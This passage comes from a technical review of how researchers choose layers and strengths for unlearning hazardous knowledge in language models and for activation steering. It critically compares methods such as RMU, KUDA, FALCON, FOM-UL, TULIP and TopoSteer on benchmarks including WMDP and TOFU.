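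Current evidence favours working on the objective and its strength before trying to locate the knowledge, except when an attacker may be able to train the model further, as with openly released weights. Location could matter in that case, but only LACUNA has tested this.

### How closely planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, and related pieces of knowledge come to share structure. Chang and colleagues saw signs of this when switching off the neurons for one naturally memorized passage also damaged the model's memory of others. Planting prevents much of this sharing. LACUNA stores the forget and retain sets in separate weights, and its invented people have few connections to the model's other knowledge.

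In LACUNA, as in ordinary training, general text also updates the weights where the knowledge is planted, so the model comes to use those weights for other text too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that aims for a cleaner separation. Like LACUNA, it confines the knowledge to be removed to chosen weights. Unlike LACUNA, it also trains the model to handle other text with those weights set to zero, so that developers can delete them after training.

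Confining knowledge to chosen neurons can also make the model worse. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) trained one set of neurons on repeated text and another on all other text. The resulting model was worse than a normally trained one even before the first set was removed, apparently because some neurons need to learn from all text. Removing the first set did further damage, so knowing where the repeated text was stored did not guarantee clean removal.

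Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured how much separation helps. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and directed biology articles into a small set of weights for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the training steps. They then applied WGA, RMU and a third method that pushes the weights away from their original values. They did not give any of the three methods the location.

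With WGA and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other text as the normally trained model did for the same amount of forgetting. With the third method, they lost about three quarters as much. Separation thus reduced the side effects of unlearning even for methods that weren't given the location of the biology knowledge. The training procedure may have changed other properties of the models too, but if the effect is general, experiments with planted knowledge will tend to underestimate the side effects of unlearning in ordinary models.

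## Rules for choosing where to unlearn, tested against fixed layers

Researchers don't know where an ordinary model stores a piece of knowledge, so they can judge a selection rule only by how well the unlearning works. The Intervention Score ranks small groups of weights, while four other recent rules choose whole layers. Two of the four favour early layers, one favours middle to late layers, and one picks a separate layer for each token to be forgotten. The papers proposing these four rules report better results than RMU, gradient ascent or other standard methods, but most of their comparisons change the unlearning objective along with the layer.

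### What each rule measures

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FALCON*, criticize existing unlearning methods for relying on grid search and offer mutual information as a way to choose the layer. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It builds on entropy, $H$, which is larger when a quantity is harder to predict. For the forget-set representations $F$ and the retain-set representations $R$ at one layer,

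$$I(F; R) = H(F) + H(R) - H(F, R)$$

Suppose a feature is active in half of the forget texts and half of the retain texts, so each entropy is 1 bit. If each forget text is paired with a retain text and the feature has the same state in both texts in 80 percent of pairs, the joint entropy $H(F,R)$ is 1.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If the two states are unrelated, the joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is zero. Hu and colleagues take low mutual information as a sign that the layer keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate, and they train the layer where it is lowest.

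Real representations have thousands of continuous entries, so Hu and colleagues have to estimate the entropies. They first compress the representations with principal component analysis, keeping enough directions to explain 95 percent of the variance. They then place a bell-shaped curve on every sample and treat the sum of the curves as the probability density. The width of each curve is $\sigma N^{-1/(d+4)}$ for $N$ samples with $d$ dimensions and standard deviation $\sigma$. With 1,000 samples, the width is a quarter of the standard deviation in one dimension but 94 percent of it in 100 dimensions, which is wide enough to blur much of the structure the estimate is supposed to detect.

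A more basic problem is that mutual information applies to quantities observed together, such as the height and weight of one person. A biology paper and a Wikipedia article are separate texts, and Hu and colleagues do not describe how they pair them. If the pairs are random, the true mutual information is zero at every layer, and any differences between layers come from the estimator. The estimates might still reflect something useful, but not the entanglement that the theory describes.

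*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AlphaEdit's, chooses layers by causal tracing. It defines a layer's causal effect as the average rise in the probability of the correct answer when the output of that layer's MLP block is restored. It computes this effect on 1,000 factual statements, takes the ten layers with the largest effects and sorts them by depth. Starting from the sixth of these and moving deeper, it considers a four-layer window around each one and accepts the first window that contains at least three of the ten. The window around layer 7 is layers 6 to 9, which the paper uses in its main layer test.

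Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, compare the sizes of two gradients at each layer:

$$\mathrm{Sig}(l) = \frac{\| \nabla_l \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} \|}{\| \nabla_l \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \| + \varepsilon}$$

A layer with gradient lengths of 6 and 3 scores 6/3 = 2, while one with lengths of 2 and 0.5 scores 2/0.5 = 4 and ranks higher. FOM-UL computes these scores once, trains the highest-scoring layers, and adds the next-ranked layer if the model has not forgotten enough.

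Unlike the Intervention Score, this ratio ignores the directions of the gradients. Ranjan and colleagues justify it with a proof about steps that leave the retain loss roughly unchanged. But if a step of length $\rho$ must leave that loss exactly unchanged to first order, the largest gain in forgetting is $\rho \|g_f\| \sin\theta$, where $g_f$ is the forget gradient and $\theta$ is its angle to the retain gradient. This gain doesn't depend on the length of the retain gradient, so under the stricter assumption the ranking should depend on the length of the forget gradient and the angle, not on the ratio.

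In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) question whether one layer can suit a whole forget set. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors and another only on the authors to be kept. They then gave the second model the forget-set questions and, at one layer, replaced its representation of the final token with the first model's. The second model predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens on its own and all of them with the first model's representation.

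The layer from which the transplant worked varied widely between tokens. This is more informative than its success at the last layers, which is almost guaranteed because little computation remains there.

In practice, no model trained without the forget set is available, so TULIP estimates this layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate representation to find the most likely token. TULIP selects the earliest layer from which the correct token stays ranked first. If the token ranks first at layer 18, drops at layer 19 and ranks first at every layer from 20 onward, TULIP selects layer 20. Training then pushes the normalized representation at that layer to be perpendicular to the correct token's output vector, which removes the signal that the logit lens uses.

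### What the rules cost

Causal tracing takes the longest of the four rules. On Zephyr-7B it took Fang and colleagues 2 hours and 10 minutes. The rest of their method, KUDA, took about 18 minutes for one pass through the data, including 12 minutes to prepare a projection that protects retained knowledge. In the time tracing took, they could have run KUDA at about seven windows of layers, not counting the time to evaluate the results. Eight windows of four layers would cover the whole model, so a coarse sweep takes little longer than tracing and measures the outcome directly.

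In response to concerns about compute, Fang and colleagues argue that tracing has to run only once per model. They found similar patterns of causal effects when they used general facts, questions about Harry Potter and questions about news. But a layer found by a sweep might be just as reusable. In model editing, the "golden" layer that Datta and colleagues chose on one dataset usually worked almost as well on another.

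The other rules need much less computation. FOM-UL needs gradients for a small batch from each set, and TULIP needs one forward pass per example. Kim and colleagues also tried two lenses that require training, one of which took 14 GPU hours, but the plain logit lens located the boundary most accurately. FALCON needs forward passes through both sets and a density estimate at each layer. Hu and colleagues argue that this is faster than a grid search but do not report its running time.

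Ranjan and colleagues report that FOM-UL took 20 minutes on Llama-2-7B, compared with 4 hours for gradient ascent on all weights. The choice of layers probably doesn't explain this speedup. They count 7 million trainable weights, but a single attention projection matrix in this model has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. They must have trained something smaller than the full matrices, and doing the same at any other layer would be just as fast.

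### Changing only the layer

The most direct test of a rule is to apply the same unlearning method to other layers. Fang and colleagues did this with KUDA on WMDP. Applying it to middle layers (12 to 15) or deep layers (21 to 24) did not remove the hazardous knowledge effectively. Applying it to layers 3 to 6 gave poor results on both forgetting and utility, even though those layers had the largest causal effects.

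Relying on the causal effect alone would therefore have led to a poor choice. KUDA avoids it only because the search starts in the middle of the ten candidates, a rule that Fang and colleagues say they based on empirical observation. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed. KUDA also worked about equally well anywhere within layers 4 to 9, which include RMU's usual layers, 5 to 7, so the test doesn't show that two hours of tracing improves on the default.

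Ranjan and colleagues varied the layers on Llama-3.2-1B, using factual questions from TOFU. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best value for privacy leakage is zero:

| Layers trained | Memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 8.80 | 2.90 |
| Highest-scoring layer | 2.35 | 4.20 | 2.85 |
| Four highest-scoring layers | 1.42 | 2.55 | 2.91 |
| Eight highest-scoring layers | 1.30 | 2.18 | 2.90 |
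| Twelve layers at all depths | 1.28 | 2.22 | 2.80 |
| First four layers | 4.80 | 7.60 | 2.05 |

The four highest-scoring layers, which were spread over the middle and late parts of the network, did far better than the first four, the only other set of four tested. Without results for the last four layers or four random ones, the test doesn't show whether choosing layers by gradient ratio works better than simply avoiding the earliest ones.

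Hu and colleagues did not test FALCON at different layers. Their ablation replaces the loss, the target vectors and a step that resolves gradient conflicts, but keeps the layer. Their evidence for the rule comes from Mistral-7B, where they compared the forget and retain gradients at the layers with the lowest and highest mutual information. The cosine between the gradients stayed closer to zero at the layer with the lowest mutual information, while at the other it fluctuated widely and was often negative, meaning that forgetting and retention conflicted. This is encouraging, but it covers only the two extremes, and little gradient conflict at a layer doesn't guarantee that unlearning works there.

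The rule also depends on the retain text. Hu and colleagues compared hazardous documents with Wikipedia, so their measure could not detect overlap with harmless knowledge of the same subjects. After they applied FALCON to Yi-6B-Chat, overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 61.9 to 60.3 percent, but accuracy on computer security fell from 72 to 23 percent and on virology from 47 to 31 percent.

Kim and colleagues ran the only test that compares a rule with a sweep over fixed layers. They used TULIP's loss on Llama-3.1-8B and TOFU. They measured forgetting by forget quality, the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and one that never saw the forget set. A high value means the test detected little difference. The rule, which chooses a layer for each token, did better than the best fixed layer, which was near the second-to-last. Moving every token's layer slightly earlier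 or later than the rule's choice made forgetting worse.

This is good evidence that the choice of layer matters for TULIP's loss, although it comes from a single random seed. The paper does not mention retuning the weight of the forget loss at each fixed layer. Layer and strength interact in RMU. If they also interact here, some fixed layers might have done better with a retuned weight.

### Adding TULIP's layers to other methods

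Kim and colleagues also applied four existing objectives at the layers that TULIP selects. Utility here measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones on knowledge it should keep:

| Method | Utility (original → TULIP's layers) | Forget quality (original → TULIP's layers) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 → 0.937 | 0.088 → 0.394 |
| NPO | 0.859 → 0.945 | 0.394 → 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 → 0.940 | 0.003 → 0.112 |
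| Gradient difference | 0.797 → 0.944 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ → 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

They conclude that the selected layers improve every method. Forget quality rose in all four cases, but RMU's utility fell slightly. The results again come from one seed, and some of the gains are hard to interpret. NPO's forget quality rose by 0.15, which is less than its standard deviation of 0.17 over three seeds in the main experiments. Gradient difference's forget quality rose by a factor of more than 30,000, but the unlearned model was still easy to tell apart from one that never saw the data.

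The large gains in utility are more convincing, but they could have a simpler cause. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO normally train all layers. With the loss at an intermediate layer, the gradient reaches only that layer and the ones before it, so the later layers are partly protected. One well-chosen fixed layer might protect them just as well. Testing this would require running these three objectives at a fixed intermediate layer too.

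RMU is the only one of the four that already used a fixed intermediate layer. Kim and colleagues searched for that layer between layers 5 and 14 and kept the retain weight at 1. The best fixed layer for TULIP's loss was much deeper, and Wang and colleagues found that layer 22 was best for RMU's forget term on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. RMU might therefore have done better if the search had included later layers.

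### How well the rival methods were tuned

A selection rule can look better than it is if its baseline runs at poor settings. The clearest example is TULIP's test on WMDP with Zephyr-7B. Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's layer only between 20 and 25, with c between 2 and 7, although Huu-Tien and colleagues had already found RMU ineffective on this model from layer 11 onward at c = 6.5. In Kim and colleagues' test, after unlearning biology, RMU scored 45.2 percent on the hazardous questions and 51.2 percent on MMLU, while TULIP scored 37.0 and 52.8. Huu-Tien and colleagues had reached 28.8 and 56.8 with RMU at layer 7, better than TULIP on both.

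Kim and colleagues set a harder task. Their retain set was harmless biology text, which is difficult to separate from the forget set, while Huu-Tien and colleagues used Wikipedia. But Fang and colleagues also tested RMU with closely related harmless text, and the resulting model scored 33.2 percent on biology and 51.9 percent on MMLU. RMU therefore caused more forgetting than TULIP, with slightly lower utility. TULIP did much better on cybersecurity, where the model scored 26.7 percent on the hazardous questions with almost no loss on MMLU.

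In the FALCON comparison, RMU ran at its default, layer 7, which both Li and colleagues' experiments and the mutual information plots favoured. On Zephyr-7B, FALCON lowered biology accuracy to 26.7 percent and RMU to 34.5 percent, and both scored 57.4 on MMLU. Since the mutual information plots favoured the layer that RMU already used, FALCON's advantage probably comes from its loss and the way it handles gradients.

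The gap was wider on Yi-6B-Chat, where FALCON reached 27.7 percent and RMU only 50.8. Hu and colleagues searched over RMU's settings but prioritized general performance, which excludes stronger interventions. Adaptive RMU reached 26.1 percent at layer 7 of Yi-6B, but its MMLU score fell to 56.5. If the search had allowed a loss that large, the gap would have looked much smaller.

For KUDA, Fang and colleagues mostly took the settings of rival methods from earlier papers. Each entry gives accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, in percent:

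| Model | RMU | KUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 29.2 / 27.9 / 56.9 | 29.9 / 26.8 / 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0 / 26.3 / 58.3 | 29.2 / 25.0 / 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 / 34.4 / 60.0 | 28.4 / 26.2 / 68.9 |

KUDA and RMU perform nearly equally on Zephyr, the model for which Li and colleagues developed RMU's settings. KUDA's lead is largest on Qwen3. Fang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen3's different architecture, but RMU settings that don't suit Qwen3 could also explain it. They tuned KUDA separately for each model and used a learning rate ten times as high on Qwen3 as on Zephyr.

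The KUDA paper ran a grid search for RMU on MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting Harry Potter text and news articles. KUDA still did better, especially on news, where its score on retained knowledge was 53.1, compared with 39.0 for RMU and 55.0 before unlearning. This is the paper's fairest comparison between complete methods. But KUDA also uses a different loss from RMU and a projection similar to AlphaEdit's, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from the layer rule.

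The baselines for FOM-UL also ran at published settings. But Ranjan and colleagues also added their layer selection to existing objectives, which better isolates its effect. On Llama-3.2-1B, it lowered NPO's memorization score from 2.06 to 1.58 and its privacy leakage from 6.94 to 2.66, with little change in utility. With gradient ascent, it lowered memorization from 4.24 to 2.96, while SURE, which trains a sparse set of modules, lowered it to 2.08. SURE preserved less utility, so neither was better overall.

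Some of the FOM-UL results need checking before anyone relies on them. The paper's averages for news articles and for Harry Potter text are identical to two decimal places for all eight models on all four measures. Separate experiments on such different texts would almost never agree so closely, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

### Early, late or different for each token

The recommended depths differ, but so do the objectives and tasks behind them:

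| Rule | Recommended depth | What training changes | Main evidence about layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | One early layer | Pushes the representation away from its original direction | WMDP |
| KUDA | Layers 6 to 9 | Pushes the representation away from its original direction | WMDP |
| FOM-UL | Middle to late layers | Makes the original answer less likely | TOFU |
| TULIP | A separate layer for each token | Removes the correct token's signal from the representation | TOFU |

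Much of the disagreement comes from the methods' different objectives, which can make an early layer suitable for KUDA but useless for TULIP in the same model. FALCON and KUDA disrupt a representation that later layers still use, so intervening at an early layer gives many later layers damaged input. TULIP can only remove an answer that can already be decoded with the output matrix, which rules out layers where the answer has not yet formed.

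The task could also matter, because both recommendations for early layers come from tests on WMDP, while both for later or variable layers come from tests on TOFU. KUDA's results on TOFU help separate the two influences. With layers chosen by the same rule, KUDA scored 91.3 out of 100 for forgetting 5 percent of the authors, and utility fell from 75.9 to 75.6. Fang and colleagues found the largest causal effects in early layers on every dataset they traced, so early layers probably work for TOFU too, at least with this objective.

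Whether that counts as success depends on the goal. A model never trained on the forgotten authors scored only 65.2 on the same measure. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by 39.9 percent, probably because a plausible wrong answer repeats much of the question's wording. For KUDA the overlap was 8.6 percent. Fang and colleagues treat a score above 65.2 as complete removal, but TULIP's forget quality is higher when the unlearned model closely matches one never trained on the data. Strong disruption in an early layer may therefore meet Fang and colleagues' standard but score poorly on forget quality.

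The models also differ in size. Ranjan and colleagues compared layers in a model with 1 billion parameters, while the other three teams mostly used models with 6 to 8 billion. Applying one objective at every depth, on both tasks and in the same model, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### How much is left to search

All four rules choose only where to unlearn, so users still need to search for the strength. TULIP leaves the least to tune, a single weight λ on the forget loss. But Kim and colleagues tuned λ separately for each benchmark, model and forget set, searching values from 0.0005 on a benchmark about business contracts to 2 on WMDP, a 4,000-fold range. They kept the value with the best forgetting under one random seed and then included that seed in the reported average, which makes the results look slightly better than they are.

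FALCON still requires users to choose a learning rate and a number of training steps. Hu and colleagues tried seven learning rates and four step counts for RMU, and used comparable ranges for FALCON. They also set a temperature for the loss and weights for the two gradients, with different weights when the gradients conflict. FOM-UL requires a score threshold, an initial number of layers, a target for forgetting and three step sizes. It also performs a small search by adding layers until the model has forgotten enough.

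KUDA has two main strength settings: β, which weakens forgetting as it grows, and τ, a cutoff that sets how much of each weight update the projection lets through. Fang and colleagues first fix β at its smallest value and lower τ until forgetting drops below a set level. They then return to a slightly larger τ and try larger values of β. With the five values of τ and three of β in their analysis, this takes about seven runs instead of the 15 in a full grid.

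They call this a principled strategy. It takes less compute than a grid search, but it still requires running and scoring the full method for each new task. The selected τ was 40 times as large for Harry Potter text as for WMDP on Zephyr. They also found that identical settings can give different results on different GPUs, so users may need to check even published settings on their own hardware.

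## Activation steering experiments on choosing layer and strength

Activation steering adds a vector to a model's hidden representations while the model runs. The vector is usually the average difference between the representations of examples that show a behaviour and those of examples that don't. Like RMU, steering requires choosing a layer and a strength, but testing a setting takes no training, so researchers can try many more combinations than they can in unlearning.

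### How behaviour and text quality change with strength

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, including double spacing, deception and impersonating Marie Curie. They built each steering vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance.

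For most behaviours, expression rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at large coefficients. A few behaviours, mostly formatting, continued to benefit from stronger steering. In the simplified theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the total probability of words from the target concept keeps rising with strength. Measured expression may fall because GPT-4.1 scored whole answers, and incoherent answers express little of any behaviour.

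The shape of the curve is better supported than the ranking of behaviours, which differed between two of Bas and Novak's experiments. In the strength experiment, they report higher peaks for personas such as pirates than for personality traits. When they compared steering with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and personas averaged 67.1.

The best coefficient also depended on how much data went into the vector. For a vegan persona, vectors built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors built from many kept improving as the coefficient rose. Bas and Novak attribute this to vectors from larger samples being more stable. The raw difference also shrank as they added examples, so the same coefficient changed the activations less, which may partly explain the effect. A coefficient can therefore fail to carry over even between two vectors for the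 same behaviour in the same model.

Bas and Novak also tested whether behaviours with a larger separation between positive and negative examples are easier to steer. Across 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. Because every test used layer 15, a behaviour best steered at another layer would look harder to steer than it is.

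### A two-stage search with a limit on capability loss

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched over both settings for seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj measured each behaviour by the probability that the model gives to the matching answer when it has two to choose from. The procedure has four steps:

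1. Steer at every layer with coefficients of −1 and +1, and find the layer where the two results differ most.
2. Try eight nonzero coefficients from −2 to 2 at the nine layers centred on that one. Keep the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
3. At that layer, measure accuracy on MMLU and two other benchmarks at each coefficient. For each direction, keep the coefficient with the largest behavioural gain among those that stay within a limit on accuracy loss.
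4. Fix both settings and test them on new questions.

For a model with 32 layers, the first two steps take 136 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 256 for the full grid. The saving depends on coefficients of ±1 being informative at every layer, because the first step could eliminate a layer that needs stronger steering.

Raj compares strengths across layers by dividing the length of the added vector by the typical norm of the representations at each layer. Adaptive RMU makes a similar correction.

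The search selected layers 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, which all have 32 layers. In Qwen2.5, which has 28, it selected layers 17 to 19, about two thirds of the way through. Bas and Novak used layer 15 in their experiments on Llama 3.1, which is within the range selected for that model, so it was probably a reasonable choice.

Raj repeated the third step with limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. A coefficient qualified only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the accuracy change stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. The largest gain available at each limit traces a frontier between behaviour and capability. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases:

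| Allowed accuracy loss | Cases with a usable nonzero coefficient | Cases that passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Across all the selected settings, the probability of the target answer shifted by nearly the same amount on new questions (0.124) as on the validation questions (0.125). At the one-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 met the accuracy requirement again.

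Some of those failures may be due to statistical uncertainty, as Raj acknowledges. For example, one of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, has 1,172 new questions. If steering changes 5 percent of the answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same. But the lower end of the interval falls more than one point below zero, so the setting fails.

Meeting the limits didn't protect abilities outside the three benchmarks. With the three-point limit, accuracy on math word problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although the test had only 64 questions. When the settings were applied to free-form answers, steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering either toward or away from hallucination raised the hallucination score.

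Raj measured the frontier at only one layer for each behaviour, and chose that layer before measuring accuracy. Another layer might give nearly the same gain with less damage, so a better trade-off could be possible.

### Narrowing the search with prompt-boundary alignment

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, propose a rule that predicts which layers are worth searching. For each of 20 concepts, such as humour or nautical language, they wrote a definition and had a language model generate five pairs of opposing prompts. They combined each pair with 100 questions, which gives 500 differences between representations at every layer. They took these at the prompt boundary, the last token before the model starts its answer. The score for layer $l$ is the average cosine between all pairs of differences:

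$$A(l) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos\big(v_i^{(l)}, v_j^{(l)}\big)$$

For example, three differences that point at 0, 10 and 20 degrees score 0.97, while three that point at 0, 60 and 90 degrees score 0.46. With many examples, the score nearly equals the squared length of the average of the differences, each first rescaled to length one. The score is therefore high where the differences point in similar directions and averaging them loses little.

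In a coarse sweep over every fifth layer and three coefficients, steering at layers with high alignment was much more likely to produce the target concept. The researchers then ran a Bayesian search of 50 trials, first over all layers and then over only the 15 with the highest alignment. In each trial, a judge model scored 100 answers for the concept and for coherence, and the search maximized the average of the two scores. Restricting the search to 15 layers cut the number of trials needed to come within 5 percent of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2, averaged over three models, and changed the final score by only 0.16 points on average.

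Users may not get the full saving, because they can't know a run's best score until the run ends. The measure also compares each run with its own best, so a restricted search that misses the best layer can still look fast. Restricting the search noticeably hurt results for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. This happened mainly where the pattern of alignment across layers differed between the prompt boundary and the answer. Users can check for this difference before steering, and Robertson and colleagues recommend a wider search if it is present.

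The saving was larger, at 42.7 percent, on Llama 3.3 70B, where 15 layers are less than a fifth of the network, compared with more than half in Gemma 2 2B. Searching the 15 middle layers instead would show how much of the benefit comes from alignment and how much from skipping the ends of the network.

Good settings formed narrow peaks for some concepts and broad plateaus for others. To explain this, the researchers compared how well activation differences aligned within the same question with how well they aligned overall. If differences align within a question but not across questions, the concept's direction changes with the context, and a single vector has to be a compromise. Concepts with more of this variation tended to take longer to tune (a rank correlation of 0.37) and reach lower scores (−0.46). These correlations are too weak to predict how a particular concept will behave.

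The best setting can depend on which model judges the answers. When three judge models scored the same answers from Gemma 3 27B, they agreed on the best of 39 settings for only 9 of the 20 concepts. They mostly agreed on how well each concept could be steered, which suggests several settings scored nearly as well as the best one.

### TopoSteer

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, select layers without any steering trials. They use about 700 pairs of examples, each with the same question but opposite answers. At each layer, they rescale every coordinate to have mean zero and standard deviation one across all the examples, then subtract one representation in each pair from the other. The layer's score is the length of the minimum spanning tree of these difference vectors, the shortest set of straight connections that links all the points. TopoSteer selects the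 layers with the longest trees.

For example, three connections of length 1 link the points (3, 0), (3, 1), (4, 0) and (5, 0), so the score is 3. Moving all four points ten units to the right changes their average but not the score. Doubling the distances between them raises the score to 6.

The score therefore depends on the average difference, which is the steering vector, only indirectly through the rescaling. It favors layers where examples differ from one another, whereas prompt-boundary alignment favors layers where they agree. The conflict is clearest in a variant of TopoSteer that first scales every difference to length one. This places the differences on a sphere, where points with lower cosines are farther apart, so low agreement tends to produce a high score.

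Nguyen and colleagues prove that spreading the examples out raises their score and lowers an older measure of how well the two classes separate. The proof doesn't show that a longer tree makes steering work better. They warn that a very long connection can mean the examples form two groups, in which case the average vector may represent neither. To detect this, they report the longest connection's share of the tree's length.

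They compared their rule with random layers from the middle third of the network and with LayerNavigator, an earlier rule that combines class separation with agreement on direction. They also tested W2S-Multi, which steers at every layer on labelled validation questions and trains a small network to choose layers for each new question. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in percent, over six tasks and three choices of how many layers to steer at once:

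| Model | Unsteered | Random middle layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length | W2S-Multi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 | 84.8 |

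The main version of TopoSteer averages 78.9 percent, LayerNavigator 78.8 and randomly chosen middle layers 77.5. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, but that count matches the results of the unit-length variant. The main version won seven, lost seven and tied one.

The unit-length variant averaged 81.5 percent, slightly above W2S-Multi's 81.3, but W2S-Multi did better on all four models other than Qwen 3B. When the unit-length variant could steer only one layer of Qwen 3B, it chose the last layer for all six tasks, so always steering the last layer would have given the same results there.

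W2S-Multi is the closest comparison with a full sweep, although some of its advantage may come from choosing layers separately for each question. It took 15.9 minutes on average to run all six tasks, compared with 8.4 for TopoSteer. The time saved is a weak reason not to measure the outcome directly.

All these tests used a coefficient of 1, so they don't show whether the ranking of layers would hold if users tuned the strength at each one. The researchers also tried many other geometric scores, distance measures and numbers of layers. Picking the best combination afterward for each model and task matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases. No single score or distance measure was best throughout, so a user who wanted those gains would have to search over scores instead of layers.

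### A linear probe that agreed with a sweep

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden representations. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used one to check their choice of layer in Gemma-2-2B. Instead of adding a fixed vector, they trained a small adapter that computes a different correction for each input, so that the model would favour the answers people prefer. They trained it at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, and layer 12 gave the lowest validation loss. Probes trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones also did best at layer 12:

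| Layer | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy (%) | 54.00 | 54.75 | 53.00 | 49.50 |

The agreement is weak evidence for probing. The validation set had 200 samples with two answers each, so layer 12 beat layer 6 by only three of 400 classifications. A random choice among the four layers would have had a one in four chance of agreeing with the sweep.

### Models that tuning didn't help

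Sometimes no layer or strength works. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies of these methods had each used only a few models. Several families showed no improvement, or got worse, even after extensive tuning.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the final layer's word probabilities with those computed from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown, instead of adding a vector. The researchers tuned it on ten models, first trying four ranges of earlier layers and then six values of a cutoff that excludes unlikely words. On a truthfulness test, the share of questions where the model preferred the true answer rose from 26 to 32 percent for the original Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 percent for Pythia. It stayed the same for five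 models and fell for three, including a drop from 44 to 39 percent for Qwen 2 72B.

These are the best results from each search, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, at least within the ranges tried. Da Silva and colleagues point instead to DoLa's assumption that correct answers gain probability gradually through the layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer.

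The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, summarize a task from worked examples and insert the result at one layer. The researchers searched every layer for both methods, and for function vectors they also tried eight strengths and built the vector from eight different numbers of attention heads. Performance still varied widely between model families and sizes. The failed search for RMU settings on Yi 1.5 9B Chat may be a similar case, although that search was much narrower.

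### What carries over to changes in the weights

A fixed vector is a more limited intervention than a weight change. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$. Ignoring normalization, steering changes the output from $Wh$ to

$$W(h + cv) = Wh + cWv$$

Steering adds the same term, $cWv$, for every text, while a weight change adds $\Delta W h$, which can be large for one kind of text and close to zero for another. Ferrao and colleagues show that their adapter, which computes its correction from the input, acts like a low-rank weight change that varies with the input.

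Training can use this flexibility to compensate for a poorly chosen site. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, changing weights that did not hold the planted knowledge worked as well as changing those that did, and Hase and colleagues' edits succeeded at almost every layer they tried. Rules for finding a useful steering direction may therefore matter less for editing and unlearning. Running RMU at every layer, with c tuned at each, would show whether prompt-boundary alignment or TopoSteer's score predicts unlearning results.

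The best depth doesn't carry over directly either. In the three 32-layer models Raj tested, steering worked best at layers 11 to 16, deeper than the early layers that suit RMU. Steering also depends on a learned direction, which RMU does not need. When Raj replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same length, the average gain fell from 0.124 to nearly zero.

Strength curves from steering are also an imperfect guide to RMU. The peak in the steered behaviour has no obvious counterpart in RMU, where incoherent answers to hazardous questions count as success. The steady loss of coherence as strength increases is more relevant, but it probably overstates the damage from unlearning at the same relative strength. This is because steering changes activations on harmless text as much as on any other text, while RMU's retain term trains the model to keep its activations on harmless text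 close to their original values.

The need to account for norms does carry over, as does the risk of losing abilities that nobody chose to protect, such as mathematics in Raj's experiments and harmless virology in those by Li and colleagues.

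## Benchmark comparisons and the score used to pick a setting

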